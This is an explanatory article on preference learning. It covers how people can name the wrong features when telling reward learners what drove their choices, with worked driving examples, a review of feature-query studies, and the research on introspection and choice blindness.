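# People naming the wrong features when explaining their preferences to learning systems

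## What a feature answer is and how it can be wrong

In preference learning, a machine learning system infers what a person wants from their reactions to examples, so nobody has to write down the objective in advance. Engineers use it for robots, driving software and chatbots. In the most common set-up, the person sees two options and picks the better one. Some systems then ask what the preference depended on. People can answer that question incorrectly even when their pick was sound.

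For example, a passenger might be teaching an autonomous car how they like to travel. A screen shows two simulated drives over the same stretch of road. The passenger prefers the first and, when the system asks why, replies "it kept to its lane". Both cars kept to their lane reasonably well, the first a little better. But the passenger preferred the first drive mainly because that car stayed well back from the traffic, while the second drove right up close to it. If both had kept the same distance, the passenger would have had almost no preference. A system that accepts the passenger's explanation will focus on lane-keeping and learn too little about distance from other cars.

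Basu, Singhal and Dragan used driving of this kind when they proposed the follow-up question for robots in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018). In what they called a *feature query*, the system asks which feature was "most responsible for the difference in your preference". A *feature answer* is the person's reply or, more loosely, anything a person says about which features matter to them.

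### Rewards, weights and choices

A *reward function* is the learner's numerical score for how good an outcome is to a particular person. Its inputs are *features*, the measurable properties of an option. Basu and colleagues used seven for their simulated car: closeness to the centre of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, alignment with the road's direction, distance to other cars, speed, use of the right-hand lane, and a term that discourages reversing. Each feature has a *weight*, a number that shows how much it counts and in which direction. A negative weight means the person wants less of the feature.

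Most work on feature answers takes the reward to be linear, which means that it is a weighted sum:

R(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + … + wₖφₖ(A)

Here A is an option, φ₁(A) is the value of its first feature and w₁ is the weight of that feature. A drive lasts some time, so the learner needs one value per feature for the whole drive. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gets this value by adding up the feature's values at every moment of a robot's movement.

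The linear form is convenient, but it can fail. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no view about bounciness, colour or size. Any feature this person named would be wrong, because no single feature was responsible for the preference.

A *comparison* is a person's choice of the better of two options. People are not perfectly consistent, so learners usually treat the choice as a matter of probability. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

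P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)]))

The larger the gap in reward, the more likely the person is to choose the better option. The *rationality coefficient*, β, sets how reliably the answers follow the true reward. When β is zero, the person is equally likely to pick either option, and when it is very high, the person always picks the one with the higher reward. Some versions of the formula, including the one in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), leave β out, which is the same as setting it to one. Only differences between the options enter the formula, so if both drives are equally fast, speed drops out of the calculation however much the passenger cares about it.

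Suppose that the two drives differ in just two features, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Drive A scores 8 for lane-keeping and 7 for distance to other cars. Drive B scores 6 and 4. The passenger's weights are 0.1 for lane-keeping and 0.6 for distance. Then:

R(A) = 0.1 × 8 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.0

R(B) = 0.1 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.0

The gap is 2.0, and with β at one the passenger chooses drive A with probability 0.88. Lane-keeping accounts for 0.2 of that gap (a weight of 0.1 times a difference of 2) and distance accounts for the other 1.8. Distance decided the choice in the sense that, without the difference in distance, the probability would have been 0.55, hardly better than chance.

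A feature's weight is easy to confuse with its contribution to a particular choice. The weight is how important the feature is to the person in general, and the contribution is the weight times the difference between the options on that feature. If a passenger who cares most about speed names speed after watching two equally fast drives, they have described their priorities accurately but answered wrongly about this pair, because speed contributed nothing to the choice.

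### Why a learner asks for the reason

It can make sense to ask for reasons even if the passenger's choices are sound, because each choice carries little information. One comparison provides at most one bit, as Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues noted in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021). A bit is what one learns from a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand, and many comparisons provide less. Bıyık's *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes the extreme case of two identical options, where either pick is equally likely and neither gives any information about what the person wants.

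A noise-free choice of A over B establishes only that 2 × (lane-keeping weight) + 3 × (distance weight) is greater than zero. Every pair of weights that satisfies this inequality remains possible, including all pairs in which both weights are positive. The learner therefore cannot determine from this choice which of the differing features made A better.

The table gives three sets of weights that fit the passenger's choice equally well. It also includes another pair of drives, in which drive C keeps its lane better (9 against 5) but drive D leaves more room for other cars (6 against 3).

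| Weights (lane-keeping, distance) | Chance of choosing A over B | Chance of choosing C over D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.6 (the passenger's own) | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Choices between A and B will never separate these weightings, no matter how often the passenger repeats them. A choice between C and D would help a good deal, but the learner has to find such a pair, the passenger has to sit through it, and seven features allow many rival explanations. Chatbots have the same difficulty on a larger scale. People who compare two replies weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes how compressing these qualities into a single verdict makes them hard to recover.

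In a feature query, the system asks the person which feature drove their preference, which the comparison alone doesn't show. If the reply is correct, picking out one of seven features can provide up to about 2.8 bits, on top of the bit from the comparison.

### Four kinds of error

In the driving case, lane-keeping is a *wrongly named feature*: the person cites it although it had little or no effect on the choice. If the learner treats the answer as correct, its weights will move towards values like those in the bottom row of the table. It will then predict that the passenger would choose drive C, which follows other cars closely, 90% of the time, when the actual rate is 20%.

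In the same answer, distance to other cars is an *omitted feature* because it affected the choice but the person didn't mention it. The two errors often occur together, but not always. A passenger who says "it stayed back from the traffic" has named the right feature but may still have left out that the braking felt smooth. Some omissions aren't the person's fault. A feature query that accepts only one reply prevents people from mentioning other features, and people have no reason to mention a feature that was the same in both options.

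People omit other features because they can't attend to everything at once. Merker and colleagues describe someone who teaches a robot to carry a knife across a cluttered kitchen. The teacher reliably keeps the knife away from the hot stove but only sometimes keeps it away from people. Merker and colleagues call a feature *underspecified* when it matters to the person but their teaching so far carries little information about it.

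A *vocabulary mismatch* occurs when the person's word corresponds to none of the learner's features, to several, or to different ones in different contexts. It differs from other failures in that the person may understand their own preference perfectly well. "It felt calm" matches none of the seven features on the list. "It was safe" might refer to distance on a motorway and to speed outside a school. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple crafting game in which the user wants the software agent to stay out of a storage area, but the agent starts without any concept of one. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) raises the possibility that person and system attach even a shared concept to different things in the world.

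The passenger's phrase "It kept to its lane" could refer to closeness to the lane's centre, alignment with the road, or use of the right-hand lane. It could also be a loose way of saying that the car did not drift towards anybody else, in which case the passenger meant distance and the learner matched the answer to the wrong feature. From the phrase alone, the learner cannot tell whether the passenger is mistaken about their reasons or it has misinterpreted their words.

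The last kind of error is to name the right features but give them the wrong importance. Suppose the passenger mentions both lane-keeping and distance and calls them equally important. The passenger's actual weights are one to six, so a learner that adopts the equal weights in the middle row of the table will again predict the wrong choice between C and D. Researchers who study this error compare a *stated weight*, the importance that a person reports, with a *fitted weight*, the importance that best explains the person's actual choices under a statistical model. The fitted weight is also an estimate, and errors in the model affect it.

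### Random slips and systematic errors

How much harm any of these errors does depends on whether it is random. Suppose a passenger makes a hundred comparisons, all based on distance, but presses the wrong button at random in thirty of them. Those thirty replies will be spread over the six other features, about five each, so distance still stands out with seventy. A learner that used the counts directly as weights would rate distance too low, but it can correct for that if it has a decent estimate of the error rate.

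A passenger might watch the lane markings because they are the easiest thing on the screen to follow, and credit lane-keeping whenever the car stays between them. That passenger would mention lane-keeping in nearly every comparison, whether there were a hundred or a thousand. Asking more questions would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the learner's estimate without making it more accurate.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), which discusses how the mental state of paid raters affects their judgments of chatbot replies, explains when errors average out. Independent errors centred on the true preference fade as labels accumulate, but errors that consistently lean in one direction remain, even when each rater errs independently. The same applies to the reasons people give, and salience is a plausible source of such a lean. When options have several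 good and bad sides, people base their judgment on whichever side is salient, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). What stands out on a screen may stand out in the same way every time, which would push the reasons people give in the same direction.

A rationality coefficient, β, does not correct for people who consistently name the wrong feature. Lowering β gives every answer less weight, which is appropriate when errors are random. But if the model assumes that people are most likely to name the feature that contributed most, no positive β can describe someone who consistently names lane-keeping when distance decided the choice.

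Systematic errors are also hard to detect. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that bias is difficult to measure when human feedback is the only source of information about the reward, because there is nothing to compare it with. The passenger's choices are the obvious check on the passenger's reasons, but they can be biased too. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, argues that people who compare options under time pressure attend to what is easy to check, and that the resulting mistakes are not "random noise around a fixed reward" and do not disappear with more data. A passenger who never noticed the other car would give both a misleading reason and a misleading choice.

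### Four views on what to do with the answers

One view is that learners should use feature answers largely as given. Basu and colleagues treat the answers as noisy evidence about the weights, assuming that people usually name the feature that contributed most. Peng and colleagues also draw conclusions from the features people don't mention. The opposite view is that learners should use choices alone, as Biyik and colleagues do. Its defenders can cite research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the option they rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) presents choice blindness as a challenge to the assumption that people can report stable preferences.

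Others hold that the vocabulary must be fixed before anyone can judge the answers. Soni and colleagues have the system learn a missing concept from examples the user labels, and only then apply the preference the user expressed with it. The remaining approach is to treat a feature answer as a prediction that may be wrong and check it against the user's choices. If a passenger said "it kept to its lane", the learner would show them a pair like C and D, where lane-keeping and distance favour different cars, and give the answer less weight if they picked D.

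## The case for using feature answers

People can often point to what matters sooner than a learner can work it out from examples. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) trained software to sort news stories and newsgroup posts by topic. Eight people labelled whole documents, as is usual, and also marked which single words and short phrases would help to tell one topic from another. On average, they took about 3 seconds to judge a word or phrase and about 14 seconds to label a document.

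Raghavan and colleagues knew the correct topic of every document, so they could calculate which words predicted it best and grade participants' answers against them. Participants found 65% of the twenty most predictive words, and 58% of the words they marked were among those twenty. For a classifier trained on fifty labelled documents, the figures were only 38% and 35%.

The team then gave the marked words ten times their normal value, but kept the unmarked words unchanged because they expected human feedback to be imperfect. In simulated training runs with only seven labelled documents, using the participants' answers raised the score for recognising stories about Hurricane Mitch from 0.04 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect. The score for telling cars from motorcycles rose from 0.35 to 0.60, though with 22 documents the gain was only 0.02. One participant could hardly tell earnings reports from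 company acquisitions but still found 14 of the 20 useful words.

This is good evidence that people can name useful features, but the participants' question was easier than a passenger's. Whether the word "Mitch" separates one hurricane from another is a fact about the articles, so the participants could answer without examining their own motives.

Maya Cakmak and Andrea Thomaz introduced feature questions to robotics when they studied what a robot learner should ask its teacher. According to Georgia Tech, 72% of their participants called feature questions the smartest. People can still answer questions they like incorrectly, so Basu, Singhal and Dragan designed their learner to account for wrong answers.

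### How the learner uses an answer

Basu and colleagues ask a feature query after each comparison. They turn their assumption that people usually name the largest contributor into a formula, which also makes near misses more likely than wild ones:

P(passenger names feature f) = exp(β w_f d_f) / [exp(β w₁d₁) + … + exp(β w₇d₇)]

Here w_f is the weight of feature f, and d_f is the absolute difference between the two drives on that feature. This β is separate from the one for comparisons but works the same way. At zero, people name features at random, and when it is very high, they always name the largest contributor. The formula keeps the sign of the weight, so it suits features scored so that more is better.

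The learner starts with a probability for every candidate set of weights. When an answer arrives, the learner multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results so they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and the learner applies it to both comparisons and feature answers.

Drives A and B from the previous section show what a feature answer can do. A was better by 2 on lane-keeping and by 3 on distance to other cars, and three weightings predicted the passenger's choice equally well. Suppose the other five features were the same in both drives, β for feature answers is 2.5, and the three weightings start out equally likely for the learner.

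| Weights (lane-keeping, distance) | Chance of naming distance | Chance of naming lane-keeping | Probability after "distance" | Probability after "lane-keeping" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.6 (the passenger's own) | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.76 |

If the passenger says "distance", the correct weighting becomes the most probable after one answer, which no number of choices between A and B could achieve. But if the passenger says "lane-keeping", the correct weighting's probability falls from a third to 2%.

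Basu and colleagues treat a passenger's comparison and feature answer as independent once the weights are fixed. A passenger who presses the wrong button in the comparison can therefore still give a useful feature answer. But this also means the learner never checks whether the named feature actually favours the drive the passenger picked. Basu and colleagues mention a stricter version that would check this, but do not use it.

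### Choosing the pairs

A learner can also learn faster by choosing which drives to show. Basu and colleagues prepared 7,000 pairs from 40 traffic situations and 19 plausible reward functions. Each drive was the best possible one under some reward function, so passengers were in effect comparing ways of driving. For every pair, the system calculates how much probability each of the fourteen possible replies (two drives times seven features) would remove from the candidate weights before rescaling. It shows the pair with the highest expected removal, a rule known as volume removal.

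In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that the volume removal rule gives its top score to a pair of identical options, from which the learner can learn nothing. They concluded that the rule works in practice only because the search usually settles on some other pair. The same proof applies to feature queries, since identical drives make all fourteen replies equally likely under every set of weights. Bıyık and colleagues recommend instead choosing pairs by expected information gain, which ranks identical options last and favours questions that the person can answer with confidence.

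Basu and colleagues also let people answer "I don't know" to the feature query, in which case the learner used only the comparison. They assumed people would do this when all the features had contributed about equally. In simulations with one set of true weights, after 40 queries, the learner put a probability of at least 0.8 on weights close to the true ones when users could skip the feature query, compared with 0.6 when they had to answer it every time.

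Oddly, the learner did much worse when it took skipping into account while choosing pairs. The probability it assigned to nearly correct weights dropped to 0.23, about the same as with comparisons alone. Basu and colleagues suspected that volume removal worked poorly with their model of skipping. Bıyık and colleagues' proof makes the selection rule a plausible cause but doesn't establish that it was responsible. The practical lesson is to let people skip but not to account for skipping when choosing pairs.

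### Simulated drivers and real ones

The main simulations tested a learner that used feature queries against one that used only comparisons, for 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 queries. When simulated users never made mistakes, the learner with feature queries did better on all four measures. It put more probability on the true weights and on weights close to them, its best guess was nearer the truth, and a car that followed the learned reward lost less of the true reward.

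Basu and colleagues then added noise to the users' answers, using estimates of β from a small pilot with real people. They ran each condition 100 times for each set of weights, and feature queries again did better on every measure. The size of the advantage is somewhat uncertain because the paper's labels may be swapped. They give a comparison β of 5 to users who answered only comparisons and 2 to users who also answered feature queries, which is the reverse of what the pilot found. If the labels are right, feature queries did better even though those users' comparisons were less reliable. If they are swapped, more reliable comparisons account for part of the advantage.

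In a further test, the learner assumed a β of 2.5 for feature answers, while the users' actual reliability ranged from random guessing to perfect accuracy. With guessing users, the learner did about as well as with comparisons alone, and it improved steadily as the answers became more reliable. This is the most attractive result for anyone who wants to use feature answers, because it suggests that bad answers at worst lose the gain in speed and leave the learner where it would have been without them.

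Ten students, all with at least a year of driving experience, took part in the main user study. Each answered 20 queries of each type, and the system learned one reward function from each set. The participants then compared the drives that the two functions produced in ten new traffic situations. They chose the drive learned with feature queries 74% of the time. They also rated it higher for matching what they wanted and for balancing safety with efficiency, and most said that the feature questions were worth the extra work.

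The result is encouraging, but the method with feature questions received more answers from the same number of queries. Twenty queries with a feature question attached to each produce up to forty answers. A fairer comparison might have matched the time people spent, which the timings by Raghavan and colleagues would make possible for documents.

The study also can't show how much of the benefit came from what people said about features. In the pilot, the estimated β for comparisons was 5.65 with feature queries and 1.6 without them. At those values, a person comparing two drives half a unit of reward apart would pick the better one 94% of the time with feature queries and 69% without. Basu and colleagues offer two explanations. When their system plans to ask about features, it picks pairs that differ on only a few of them, and such pairs may be easier to compare. Participants also felt that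 the feature questions made them better at comparing, rating that statement 6.0 out of 7 on average.

Under either explanation, the learned reward would improve even if the system discarded the feature answers. Some later evidence supports the second. Merker and colleagues showed people an explanation with each comparison that directed them to the features in doubt, and this significantly improved how well the robot recovered their reward. Here the system named the feature, and the person only had to look at it.

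The increase in β from 1.6 to 5.65 may overstate how much more accurate people became. β measures reliability per unit of reward, so if one method shows pairs that are closer together in reward, the same share of correct picks produces a higher β.

### What comparisons cannot settle

Feature answers seem to speed up learning, but a stronger argument for them is that comparisons alone can't answer some questions. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot arm to fetch a box big enough for toys. In every comparison, the big box is red and the small one is blue. A learner that prefers red fits these choices perfectly but will fetch the wrong box when the colours change.

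Their system accepts reasons in ordinary language. It turns each robot movement and each reason into a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. It then splits the movement's vector into a part that points the same way as the reason's vector and a remainder. Training pushes the first part to account for the preference, and the stricter version of the method also pushes the remainders of the two movements to score the same.

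Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulated tasks with a large and a small cube, and swapped the colours after training. On the task of picking up the larger cube, a learner trained on two tasks ranked 60% of the new pairs correctly without reasons and 82% with them. When the learner worked from camera images, it ranked 17% correctly without reasons and 71% with them. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy with reasons to 91%, but more comparisons barely helped learners trained without reasons. Accuracy still reached 78% when only a quarter of the pairs came with reasons.

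A program generated all of these reasons. In the cube tasks, it always gave the correct reason, that the cube was larger. In other tasks, it picked reasons at random and was more likely to pick a feature the more it contributed, much as in Basu and colleagues' formula. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume reliable reasons. But if the comparisons don't separate size from colour, the learner can't use them to correct a person who says "because it was red". Within a single task, a feature answer is therefore most valuable when nothing else could reveal a mistake in it.

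Evidence from reasons that people gave is more mixed. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used written feedback on chatbot replies from more than 7,000 annotators. A language model turned the comments into yes-or-no judgements on principles, such as whether a reply was clear. The team trained one reward model on these judgements and another on choices between similar replies. The first scored 83.6 against the second's 78.5 on RM-Bench, and 76.3 against 68.9 on JudgeBench. Both tests measure whether a reward model can identify the better reply.

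Some of this gain came from telling the model which principle to apply to each kind of test question. With one principle fixed throughout, its scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9, still ahead on both tests. Wang and colleagues kept a principle only if all the annotators of a reply had mentioned something similar, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. A looser filter kept nearly three times as much data and gave worse results. Requiring agreement protects against one person's odd remark, but a conspicuous feature that all the annotators mention will still pass the filter.

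Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the passenger's in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They collected human answers to 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot, with tags such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness" explaining each choice, and trained the learner to predict both the choices and the tags. When the learned reward had a small influence on the robot, this method raised the share of successful runs from 66.7% to 73.3%, and in blind comparisons three annotators preferred the resulting behaviour about twice as often.

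A version without any reasons did just as well, though. Nayak and colleagues trained it on the choices, with a penalty for rewards that were very large or changed sharply from moment to moment. It succeeded in 75.0% of runs. When they doubled the influence of the learned reward, it reached 81.7%, against 68.3% for the version with tags. With so little data, almost any sensible constraint may help a learner, so an improvement after adding reasons doesn't prove that the reasons were accurate. Other researchers have extended feature queries. Peng and colleagues, for example, ask people to compare two options one feature at a time.

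### The same wrong answer again and again

The claim that bad feature answers only slow learning is based on simulations in which the errors were random and so largely cancelled out. In the test with mismatched reliability, Basu and colleagues also set β for comparisons to infinity, so the learner ruled out any weights that predicted a wrong choice, and no number of bad feature answers could have restored those weights.

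Real errors may lean in one direction. The paper cites earlier work by its three authors and two colleagues, in which people thought they wanted an autonomous car to drive as they did but actually wanted a more defensive one. People could misjudge the reasons for their preferences just as consistently.

This example uses invented weights and the β values from the noisy simulations, which are 2.5 for feature answers and 2 for comparisons. A passenger's true weights are 0.9 for distance and 0.1 for lane-keeping. The learner considers only these weights and the reverse, and starts with both equally likely. In every pair, one drive is better by 1 on distance and the other is better by 1 on lane-keeping. The passenger always correctly picks the drive with more distance, but always says lane-keeping was the reason.

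The chance of hearing "lane-keeping" is 1 / (1 + e^2.0), or about 12%, under the true weights and 88% under the rival weights, so each wrong answer multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by e^2.0, about 7.4. The chosen drive's reward is 0.8 higher than the other drive's under the true weights and 0.8 lower under the rival weights, so each correct choice multiplies the odds in favour of the true weights by e^1.6, about 5.0. Together, the two answers in each round multiply the odds in favour of the rival by e^0.4. After ten rounds, the learner's odds are e^4, or about 55 to 1, in favour of the rival weights, even though the passenger chose the correct drive every time.

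The general rule follows from the same sums. Both factors have the form e^(0.8β), so after n rounds the odds in favour of the rival are

e^(0.8 × n × (β for feature answers − β for comparisons))

In this set-up, someone who always names the wrong feature will always win the argument against their own choices if the learner trusts feature answers more than comparisons. Extra rounds only make the learner more certain. The outcome is very sensitive to the two settings:

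| β for feature answers | β for comparisons | Odds after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 (noisy simulations) | 55 to 1 for the rival |
| 3.8 | 5.65 (pilot, with feature queries) | 2.7 million to 1 for the truth |
| 3.8 | 1.6 (pilot, comparisons only) | 44 million to 1 for the rival |
| 1 | 2 | 3,000 to 1 for the truth |

The second row is a point in favour of Basu and colleagues, because with the values they measured in the pilot, correct choices would easily outweigh the wrong answers. The wrong answers would also have to be very consistent to mislead the learner. With β at 2.5 and 2, and with every choice correct, the passenger would have to name lane-keeping more than 90% of the time. If the passenger's choices were as unreliable as the learner expects, about 77% would be enough. If the passenger named the two features equally often, the answers would cancel out and do no harm.

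The illustration also understates the problem. The passenger keeps crediting lane-keeping even though the rejected drive was better at it, and the stricter answer model that Basu and colleagues left aside could detect that. A more natural mistake is to credit lane-keeping when the preferred drive was better on both features, as with drives A and B. If A is better by 1 on each, both hypotheses predict the choice equally well, so the comparison provides no evidence against the rival. Ten wrong answers then favour the rival by e^20, or about 485 million to 1. A lower β for feature answers would slow this drift but not reverse it. To reverse it, the learner needs pairs in which each drive is better on a different feature.

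### Trusting the answers less

A supporter of feature answers can respond by giving them less influence. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when a learner assumes the wrong β. They used demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, but the mathematics applies to any answer of this form. The probability of a mistaken answer under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the illustration, the true weights give "lane-keeping" a 31% chance with β at 1, 12% at 2.5 and 2% at 5. Overestimating people's reliability did much more harm in their simulations than underestimating it, so they advise erring on the low side.

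This advice has little downside here. Basu and colleagues set β for feature answers at 2.5, below the pilot estimate of 3.8, and report that lower values did not greatly reduce performance. Ghosal and colleagues also suggest measuring β by giving people a known reward function, asking them to answer according to it, and checking how often they are right. Someone who always named the wrong feature would get a β of zero, and the learner would ignore their answers. But a passenger who has just read that distance counts for 0.9 can look up the right answer and may still be wrong about their own reasons.

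Theoretical results are mixed on how much a flawed model of people matters in general. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a tiny bias in someone's behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward if an adversary places the bias carefully. They also proved that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the expected error in the reward grows at most linearly with the error in the model. The second result is reassuring for small departures from the assumed answer model, but a passenger who always gives an answer that has a 12% probability under the model is a larger one.

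*Human irrationality* (2021) is more relevant to large, regular errors. In its simulations, learners inferred the reward very badly when they treated a systematic bias as random noise, but did much better when they assumed the correct type of bias, in many cases even if they had its strength wrong. A corrected answer model could apply this by accounting for people's tendency to name whichever feature is most conspicuous.

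Whether feature answers need such a correction depends on how accurately people report what influenced their choices. The pilot's β of 3.8 is encouraging because it implies that people would name the right feature about 95% of the time in pairs like those in the illustration. However, it came from a few users, and people could regularly get one feature wrong even if their average accuracy is high. In the main study, Basu and colleagues did not know the participants' true weights, so they could judge the drives produced from the feature answers but not the accuracy of the answers.

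## The case for learning from choices alone

Some researchers would rather not ask for reasons, because they think the passenger picks a drive first and puts together an explanation only when the system asks for one. An explanation like "It kept to its lane" would then describe what the passenger thinks good driving involves, which may have little to do with why they picked drive A. These researchers think the learner should instead show more pairs and work out the weights from the passenger's picks.

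This argument holds even if people are usually right, because a consistent mistake about one feature can be enough to mislead a learner. Learning from choices alone is also normal practice for chatbots, where annotators usually record only which of two replies is better.

### Explanations that sound right

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known experiment on whether people can name what influenced their choices. In what looked like a consumer survey, 52 people examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had affected them, nearly everyone denied it.

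Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, using ideas they share with others in their culture, rather than by remembering how they made it. Most people would accept knit or sheerness as a reason to like a pair of stockings, but not its position on a table.

If explanations come from shared ideas, outsiders should be able to guess them. Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged her on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence their own judgements. In the table, a correlation of 1 means two patterns match perfectly and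 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers correctly identified what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, but so did the outsiders. On the other three judgements, the two groups largely agreed and were both wrong. Liking is the judgement closest to a preference, and the readers knew nothing useful about what had caused theirs. Asking more people wouldn't fix errors of this kind, because they would all draw on the same ideas about what causes such judgements.

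But each correlation in the test covers only five facts, and comparing averages would hide a reader who knew something particular about her own reactions. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, fitted weights to each person's choices separately and found that people often reported those weights accurately, and better than observers did.

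Nisbett and Wilson's account can explain why people name conspicuous features that had no effect. They cite a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned this hint. Maier had also shown some participants a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless. They all credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

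People wrongly named the twirling weight and omitted the swinging cord. Lane-keeping is a similarly tempting answer, since everyone knows that good drivers stay in their lanes.

Nisbett and Wilson did expect people to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals. Distance to other cars is noticeable and plausible, so a passenger influenced by it has a fair chance of naming it. But in a list of seven sensible driving features it has six plausible rivals, which makes a wrong answer more likely.

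The stocking experiment is a weak argument against relying on people's answers about which features matter to them. The pairs were identical, so no property of the stockings could have been a correct answer. Position influenced the choice, but people don't value it in stockings, and a designer can cancel its effect by shuffling the order. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who use this experiment to discredit introspection have misidentified introspection's proper targets.

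Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had looked for situations where people would be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Ben Newell and David Shanks also dispute the wider evidence, arguing in a 2023 book that much of the evidence for unconscious decision-making fails to replicate. Dewey reviews the book in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*.

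### Reasons for choices nobody made

The stockings experiment showed a pattern across a group but couldn't prove that any one shopper's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do that in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the person the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

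Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everything they said afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26%. They noticed more swaps when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but did no better with pairs that looked less alike. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

Participants explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as choices they had. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they hadn't chosen, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Johansson and colleagues named this effect choice blindness.

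In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu repeated the test in March 2026 with the kind of comparisons used to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each compared twenty pairs of replies. For ten of the pairs, they then had to justify their choice on a page that showed one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." For four of these ten pairs, the page showed the reply they had rejected.

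Across the 200 swaps, participants objected 18 times, so 91% went unnoticed. Thirty-nine of the fifty missed all four. The unnoticed swaps produced three kinds of justification:

| Content of the justification | Number | Share of all swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that this was not the chosen reply | 18 | 9% |
| Refers to the reply the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Refers to the swapped reply | 42 | 21% |
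| Too vague to match either reply | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose a reply that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised that reply for its "specific and accurate information". Language models did most of the sorting in the table, so the exact split is uncertain, but the explicit objections are easy to count.

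### What the swaps prove

These experiments show that people can invent a reason without realising it, but not that they were unable to report their original reason. The experimenter had swapped the chosen item for another and presented it as the participant's choice. Someone who believes that the reply on the page is the one they chose may simply describe what is good about it. An ordinary feature query involves no swap, so the same habit would at least lead the passenger to describe the drive they picked.

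Some participants also gave reasons that fitted only their original choice. In one of Johansson and colleagues' examples, a person holding a photograph of a solemn face said they had chosen the woman for her smile. In Wu's experiment, participants gave a justification specific enough to trace for 111 of the unnoticed swaps. Of those justifications, 69 (62%) matched the original choice, a high share given that only the other reply was on the page.

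But people can remember what a reply contained without knowing why they preferred it. Someone who says the chosen reply had more detail about Columbus may be recalling the detail correctly and only assuming that it caused their preference, as Nisbett and Wilson would predict. We therefore can't use the swaps to measure how often people are right about the reasons for their genuine choices. Johansson and colleagues acknowledged the same limit in their own data. After a swap, they could identify some clearly false and some clearly truthful reasons, but they couldn't do this when participants were shown the photograph they had chosen.

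A learner can at least make choice blindness less likely by keeping both options on the screen while it asks for the reason. Wu notes that professional annotation platforms often do this.

### When explaining changes the preference

Asking people for reasons could do harm even if the learner discarded the answers, because people may change their minds while explaining. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who didn't.

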